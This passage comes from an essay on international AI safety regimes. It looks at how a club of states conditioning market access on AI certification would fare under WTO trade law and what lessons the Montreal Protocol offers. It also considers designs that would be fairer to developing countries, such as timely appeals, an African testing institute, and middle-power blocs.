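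A small club would probably not get this benefit. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. The dolphin agreement did not qualify because new countries could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. If 15 rich countries wrote an AI standard and chose whom to admit, a court could decide that the standard was not international. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose could have a better chance of qualifying if any WTO member were able to join on fair terms.

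The agreement also might not cover a country certificate. It applies to rules about a product's characteristics or how producers make it, and a requirement on the number of inspectors at a Kenyan agency does not obviously concern either. If the agreement does not apply, the club would have to defend the certificate under the GATT.

The agreement requires governments to take account of developing countries' financial, trade and development needs when they write product rules. Developing countries need not adopt international standards that don't suit those needs, and richer members should offer them technical help.

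These promises are hard to enforce. Indonesia tested some of them after the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. In 2012 Indonesia won its claims that the ban was discriminatory and that it took effect too soon, after three months instead of the usual minimum of six. But it failed to prove that the United States had ignored its needs as a developing country. A Kenyan lawyer would therefore be wise to argue unequal treatment and short deadlines first.

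### When the product is an online service

The Nairobi firm probably exports a service. Its software runs on a server and hotels use it over the internet, so nothing passes through customs. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not cover services, which fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services.

Under that agreement, a government generally may not favour one member's services over another's. But its duties to open its market and to treat foreign companies no worse than its own apply only in sectors where it has promised to do these things. Many governments made their promises in the 1990s, before anyone sold language models. Kenya would first have to show that the EU's promises covered the email assistant.

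Existing trade commitments can cover services delivered through new technology. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting, and in 2005 the Appellate Body held that an American commitment on "other recreational services" had opened the sector. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. It also ruled that talks with Antigua were not a milder alternative, because their outcome was uncertain. The United States lost because another of its laws seemed to let American companies take bets on horse races online. An AI club would have a similar problem if it barred foreign services while its own companies sold equally risky ones.

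The services agreement also lets a government recognise safety certificates from some countries and not others, but the government must give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate similar recognition. An arrangement open only to invited countries would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

How these rules apply to a downloaded model is unsettled. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members still debate whether the rules on goods, services and intellectual property should apply to digital trade. Their 1998 agreement not to charge customs duties on downloads and other electronic transmissions lapsed on 30 March 2026. By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed among themselves to ban such duties permanently. The other members could in principle tax a foreign model that a club might have barred.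 That would be milder, but a tax on outsiders alone would still need a legal justification.

### Rules that favour domestic AI

Safety is only one reason governments treat foreign AI differently. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Susan Aaronson (2025), who directs a research centre on digital trade, argues that several rich countries are trying to build their own AI industries in ways that could breach the trade norm against discrimination, whether or not they mean to. She points to export controls on chips, demands for local content, and subsidised computing that foreign firms cannot use. The EU's "AI factories", for example, offer supercomputers only to European organisations.

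She adds that these policies could alienate developing countries, which need AI to stay competitive but have to pay for it in the countries that subsidise it most heavily. She finds that most countries have not adopted such policies, and those that have tend to be wealthy and already strong in AI.

Aaronson says only "could", and she does not test any policy against particular treaty articles. Several of her examples do not concern safety. One that does is the AI Act's disclosure duties, which she says are not meant to discriminate but might look discriminatory because most high-risk systems are American or Chinese. That appearance is a weak basis for a legal complaint if a European developer of the same kind of system has the same duties.

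Her evidence is more useful for judging motives. Suppose a club's founders keep foreign start-ups off their public supercomputers, subsidise their own developers, and then reject the start-ups' products for lack of a certificate. The founders would find it harder to convince a WTO panel that the certificate was not disguised protectionism.

### The security exception

Trager and colleagues also mention an exception for action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Unlike the ordinary exceptions, it does not require states to avoid arbitrary discrimination, so the shrimp rulings would hardly matter if governments could use it whenever they liked.

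The wording they quote is only part of the exception. Apart from duties under the UN Charter, the exception covers only actions that concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or that a government takes during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether its action qualifies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found one between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 panels rejected the same defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency that could justify the tariffs.

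On the panels' reading, the exception may well cover chips likely to end up with a hostile army. It would be hard to apply it to a Kenyan AI assistant for hotels, or to chips for a university in Nairobi, just because Kenya's AI regulator is short of staff. A real crisis, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks between states, could change that.

The security exception gives governments a reason to call a safety rule a security rule. Aaronson observes that the United States withholds chips, data and capital from China but not from Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian. Washington would need a good explanation for a safety condition that treated similar countries so differently, but if it called the condition a security measure, it would say that it didn't have to explain. Developing countries therefore have an interest in making founders state the legal basis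 for a rule before it takes effect.

### What a legal win is worth

A WTO panel's ruling binds the losing country once WTO members adopt it, but an appeal prevents adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges, so a losing country can avoid a binding ruling by appealing. The United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

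The United States has itself appealed to the empty Appellate Body. In February 2026 it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats and appealed against a panel ruling on its tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It had already appealed against the steel rulings. But developing countries have done the same, including Indonesia in 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year.

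The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says it is a myth that the system does not work, although she admits that an appeal now "goes into the void". Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis, according to *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). In late November Brazil asked for a panel on American import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Some losing members choose not to appeal, and many disputes end in a settlement.

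The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement is a partial substitute, and Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join it. Its members promise to send appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. It had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The EU, China and Brazil are members, and Barbados was among the latest to join, but the United States is not a member. A member could therefore get a binding ruling on a European AI condition, but Indonesia could not get one on American chip controls even if it joined.

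The next important ruling on conditions of this kind may concern the EU's carbon border charge. India has objected loudly, but it was Russia that requested a panel. The EU (2026) opposed the request in July and called the charge non-discriminatory and even-handed.

A small country may gain little even from a binding victory. When the United States kept its betting laws, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million. A country that small can't put much pressure on Washington by restricting trade, and trying may hurt its own consumers. Developing countries would have more weight if they brought a case together, as the four shrimp exporters did.

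The shrimp exporters got the guidelines changed, but five years passed between their first request for talks in October 1996 and the final ruling in October 2001. With a delay that long, the Nairobi firm would probably lose its German and Spanish customers for good, and WTO rulings do not normally compensate for past losses.

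## Which club designs answer the objections

A firm that would lose its customers long before a WTO ruling needs protection in the club's own rules. The founders could provide it in several ways, most of which would require them to give up something they value.

### An appeal that arrives in time

Unlike the original shrimp scheme, an AI club could give written reasons for a refusal and let a government or a firm appeal to judges who don't work for any member state. If the judges had to decide within sixty days, and the product stayed on sale until they ruled, the Nairobi firm would keep its German clients while it argued that its email assistant is harmless.

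A dangerous model could cause serious harm within sixty days, so the club would need an emergency exception, and officials would be tempted to call every case an emergency. Some evidence would also have to stay secret. If a model failed because it explained how to make a pathogen, the club could not give the appellant the transcript. It could let a security-cleared lawyer read it on the appellant's behalf, which is fairer than withholding it entirely, but the appellant could not check the lawyer's work.

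One member could disable the appeals process by blocking the appointment of judges, as happened at the WTO. Since 2011, the UN Security Council has limited this kind of obstruction for people on its list of Al-Qaida suspects. When an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. With a similar default, one hostile founder could not keep Kenya out by stalling.

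### Duties and votes

A club could put its heaviest duties on companies that train frontier models, and on governments only if such companies or very large data centres operate in their territory. Kenya would not have to build a licensing agency just for an email assistant. The club would give up little safety while so much of the world's computing power is in the United States and China. If a large data centre were planned in another country, that government's duties could begin when construction starts. This design does nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

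Giving developing countries a vote on the rules answers the objection that they have no say in them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate regulation and share chips among trusted partners. Ryan argues that a safety regime needs information about the places where the danger is and the consent of those who must comply, and that a closed coalition would struggle to get either. He wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in writing the standards for testing and reporting.

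Wide membership would help much more with consent than with inspection. Malawi's vote might make the rules more legitimate, but inspectors could enter laboratories in California or Hangzhou only if the United States and China joined, and both may stay out if other members can outvote them. Trager and colleagues propose a board with seats for frontier and non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society. That could work, but a delegate with no staff to read a long evaluation report will probably vote as an ally advises.

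Orembo reports two remarks from the UN's Geneva dialogue. A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. A vote would help with Pakistan's complaint, but addressing Costa Rica's requires laboratories and testers.

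### An African testing institute

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. Africa's 54 countries differ widely in capacity, and she thinks few could sustain a sophisticated institute of their own. A shared one could build on the African Union's existing data policy framework and AI strategy. With sixty evaluators, or about one for each country, it could include virologists, security specialists and speakers of Hausa and Amharic.

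Such an institute would reduce Africa's reliance on evidence from elsewhere, and it could test for failures that frontier evaluations tend to miss. Orembo wants civil society groups involved because they often see harms before officials record them. These groups would be especially useful for finding risks that no laboratory test can detect, such as a welfare office that ignores appeals. Kenya's communications regulator already runs a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications, which could supply similar evidence.

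The institute would need funding, and the African Union relies on foreign donors for much of its programme spending. If the donors were a club's founders or the developers, they could steer what the institute tests. Its staff would also have to choose which of some 2,000 African languages to test in first, and speakers of the smaller ones would probably wait a long time.

A market condition could give new safety institutes access to unreleased models, which money can't buy. Existing institutes get that access through voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo points out, and a developer has little reason to offer the same to a new institute in Addis Ababa. If a club required developers to give any recognised institute access before they could sell to members, the African testers would have a right to it.

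The club would also have to act on the institute's findings. If the institute found that a model confuses two medicines in Hausa, but regulators in Berlin certified it anyway because German patients were safe, the finding would change nothing. A better rule would require the developer to answer any serious finding from a recognised institute before the model's certificate could be renewed.

### Guaranteed access

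A country can meet every standard in Trager and colleagues' plan and still not get chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a similar gap. It would stop states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips and treats access to chips as a key incentive to take part, but it doesn't guarantee that certified states can get them.

A real guarantee would require exporting governments to give up the right to refuse certified members, except on grounds listed in advance, and to give notice before any cut-off. Ninety days' notice of the June order against Anthropic's models would have let foreign customers move their work elsewhere in an orderly way.

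Developing countries need more than permission to buy. Chan, in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, argues that a superior model may be of limited value if it is too expensive, works badly in Vietnamese, or disappears because of an export restriction. The guarantee would deal with export restrictions, but developers would need to make separate commitments on prices and languages.

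The obvious weakness is that the United States would have to sign. ECFR's *Capability club* says middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's, should make guaranteed access a priority, partly to defend themselves against cyberattacks. But it warns that a superpower can exploit a special relationship, and says Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. If Britain is exposed to such pressure, Kenya would need a promise backed by more than good intentions. Keeping a copy on Kenyan servers would make the promise harder to break, but would also give thieves another place to steal the model from. Guaranteed access seems the hardest of these choices to obtain.

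### How the ozone treaty won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined trade bans with help for poorer members. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Two dozen states and the European Community signed it at the start, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

From 1990, the treaty barred parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, it also barred them from exporting the chemicals to non-parties and from importing non-parties' refrigerators and car air conditioners if these contained CFCs. But a non-party could escape the ban if the parties found that it was obeying the limits. An AI club could copy this by admitting products from a country that has no certificate but supervises its developers properly.

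The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but inspecting a circuit board won't show whether it was cleaned with them. An import ban on anything with uncertified AI in its supply chain is much closer to the rejected circuit-board ban than to the refrigerator ban, which the parties kept.

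The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay every limit by ten years. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

China and India did not think this was enough. Together they had over a third of the world's people and used only a few per cent of its CFCs, but both expected to build many refrigerators. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that Western companies would profit from selling the substitutes.

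Developing countries got better terms in London in June 1990, when the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay their extra costs of complying. The United States had opposed new money until a few weeks earlier. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries, above all China and India, joined. The amended treaty also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that could not comply because this help had not come could notify the secretariat, and nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties had met to consider the problem. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

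Developing countries also gained power over the rules. They hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee. If the parties can't agree, tightening an existing limit requires a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting.

Defenders of penalties can fairly say that the ban was already law when China and India negotiated, though critics can reply that it had not been enough to bring either country in. London changed the calculation for countries deciding whether to join by cutting the cost of complying, and it left the penalty alone. One treaty cannot show how well the fund would have worked without the ban.

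China and India could also have wrecked the treaty by making CFCs for their own markets, and the rich countries knew it. Malawi lacked that power but benefited from the terms that larger states had won. An AI club's founders would feel less pressure to pay, because most developing countries can't undo the club's work by staying out. India may be able to bargain as it did in 1990, but African states would probably have to bargain together.

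### Where AI differs from CFCs

The treaty controlled products that people could replace. Chemical companies developed substitutes quickly once they expected limits, and a refrigerator running on a different gas keeps food just as cold. Developers can't make a similar substitution in frontier AI, because the skill that lets a model find flaws in a bank's software for the bank also lets it find them for a thief.

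A few large firms made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These firms could also sell the substitutes, which gave them a reason to accept the treaty. Few companies train frontier AI models either, which favours rules aimed at developers. But a refrigerator factory has to keep buying refrigerant, whereas anyone with an open-weight model can copy it for almost nothing.

Governments could also count CFCs by the tonne, and scientists could check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than it should have been. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the excess to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. Training runs can't be detected in the atmosphere this way, though a very large data centre is hard to hide.

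Incident reports are the closest substitute, and governments have taken a small step towards sharing them. After an October meeting of leaders who back the Call for Control, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for sharing reports, including reports of near misses, as aviation does (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). Unlike evidence from the air over Korea, these reports depend on companies and governments disclosing their own failures.

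Ten extra years would be far too long for dangerous frontier models, which could change radically in that time. But longer deadlines make sense for institutions in countries that don't train such models. Malawi could wait to create a regulator until it plans its first large data centre, while developers everywhere would have to test their models immediately. This delay would do little to reduce the club's safety. The arrangement would fail if the founders set a fixed date and then did nothing to help Malawi meet it.

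Funding would probably be affordable if the founders kept the duties small. If sixty developing countries each needed a thirty-person agency costing $3 million a year, the total would be $180 million a year, about the ozone fund's annual budget for 2018 to 2020. The total could be many times higher if every country also had to run its own biological and cyber tests, so pooling the tests would save donors more than careful budgeting would. A fund can also fail because donors pay late, so an AI club should copy the London rule that protects a country from penalties when promised help has not arrived.

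### LaForge and Orr's proposal

Rich countries need not be the ones to set the condition. In an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as countries with influence over AI companies. They also want governments to share testing facilities and incident reports, and to agree on red lines for frontier development ahead of the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

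India, Brazil and South Africa would help write the rule and companies in California would have to comply with it, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. The Nairobi firm would be exempt as long as the rule applied only to frontier developers. A rule that covered every "AI company" would place the same burden on small firms as before, even though developing countries had helped write it.

Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) had already made a similar argument in February, saying that middle powers have enough collective market weight to enforce standards and can build coalitions without being suspected of seeking hegemony. It noted that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both said in Davos that they would welcome slower progress but could not slow down alone. If they meant it, companies might put up less resistance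 than expected to a rule that also bound their competitors.

The market is large, since the EU and the other five countries produce about 30% of the world's output at 2025 exchange rates. A company that earned a quarter of its revenue there would not give it up to avoid paying for an audit. It would worry far more about delays and the chance of failing the audit.

But the EU produces more than half of that output, while India, Brazil and South Africa together produce about 6% of the world's total. The bloc could survive losing South Africa but not the EU, so unless the members agreed on votes that did not depend on market size, the EU could get its way by threatening to leave. The shared rule might then be European law that other countries had also signed. The developing members can offer more than current sales, since companies hoping to grow will find more new users in India and Brazil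 than in Germany.

In an Indian version of the argument, Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* says a bloc of middle powers would be too large to bully, and could threaten to switch to open-weight models if the US restricted access to American ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and a bloc that demanded audits from OpenAI could not fairly accept an untested Chinese model. With a safety condition in place, the bloc could switch only to models that passed its own tests.

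Testing capacity would be a problem at first, though perhaps not the decisive one, because the EU's AI Office and the safety institutes of India, Japan and South Korea could probably assemble a competent team together. Getting the models would be harder. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety tests. If Washington did the same to the bloc's testers, OpenAI could not comply even if it wanted to, and the bloc would have to waive its condition or do without the model.

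Losing access to American AI would hurt the bloc's members. Middle powers buy a large share of their digital services from American companies and have little chance of catching up in AI, as Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias* points out. Hospitals and banks inside the bloc might lose their best defences against cyberattacks. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs. The Jakarta Post reported that Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

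The countries would have to stay united under that pressure, and their record so far is mixed. South Africa and the European Commission signed the Call for Control at its launch, but India, Japan, Brazil and South Korea did not. India, Japan and South Korea instead signed a declaration with Washington on protecting AI supply chains, which proposes a working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" (The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*). The two groups overlap, since Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both texts. But India prefers voluntary measures to rules on the technology itself, and it is already in a dispute with the EU over carbon.

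Washington could split the bloc by offering early access to whichever member dropped the condition first, and each government would have reason to fear that a neighbour would accept. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, advises safety advocates to shift their focus in these countries from global governance to national interests. That advice applies here because a government is more likely to keep a burdensome condition if its own banks and hospitals benefit from it.

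A smaller first step would be easier to defend. Brookings, an American think tank, calls a collective effort by middle powers crucial but says it should stay modest and aim to preserve choice and bargaining power. The bloc might begin by requiring incident reports and access for testers after release, which Washington would find harder to portray as a blockade. The bloc could demand tests before release once its members had shown they could run them quickly. Britain could make a large difference by joining because it has one of the strongest testing institutes. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to lead on a global AI agreement, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027.

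### AI clauses in regional trade agreements

Regional blocs could attach conditions to trade agreements they already have. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published in September 2026, argues that this would give governments a strong reason to comply, and that small, like-minded groups move faster than the whole world. Its model is the digital agreement between Singapore and Australia, which has binding rules on data flows but treats AI only as an area for cooperation. The article suggests making the AI part binding too and extending the approach to larger agreements such as the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain.

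The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the nearest test. Its Digital Economy Framework Agreement is to have the force of a treaty and include provisions on AI. A regional agreement can also address risks that matter locally. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images and recordings, are already disrupting elections in the region. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned the chatbot Grok because people used it to make deepfakes. The three governments restricted a foreign company's product without needing a certificate from anyone.

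Binding clauses would be a sharp change for ASEAN, though. Another Lowy Institute article describes how ASEAN works through consensus and voluntary roadmaps, which gives members with very different economies room to catch up. A clause that made Laos's trade depend on its AI regulator would remove that room and repeat the problem of country certificates within the region. A clause that set requirements for developers before they sold a frontier model anywhere in ASEAN would avoid both problems, and developers would find ten or so countries asking together harder to ignore than Laos alone.

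Rules adopted by a regional group can also come from outside the region. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Australia, which does not belong to ASEAN, used the group's summit to promote its own AI safety standards while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China. Southeast Asian governments may well like the standards, but if they adopted them as a condition of trade, a rich country would still have written the rule.

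Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* (2026) warns that one country could dominate a region's rules and set entry thresholds that squeeze out the others. Global Times is a party newspaper, and China has its own standards to promote in the region, but the warning is still sound. The Lowy article grants that a dominant economy may have outsized influence, but replies that some binding governance is better than none. Whether that is true depends on the clause, because countries can abandon a bad voluntary guideline immediately, while changing a trade agreement may take years.

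Several regional rulebooks could also leave the Nairobi firm filling in different forms for ASEAN, Europe and the African Union. The blocs could avoid most of this by accepting one another's test results while keeping their own rules. A developer would then test a model's Kiswahili safeguards once, at the African institute, and regulators in Jakarta and Berlin could rely on the report.
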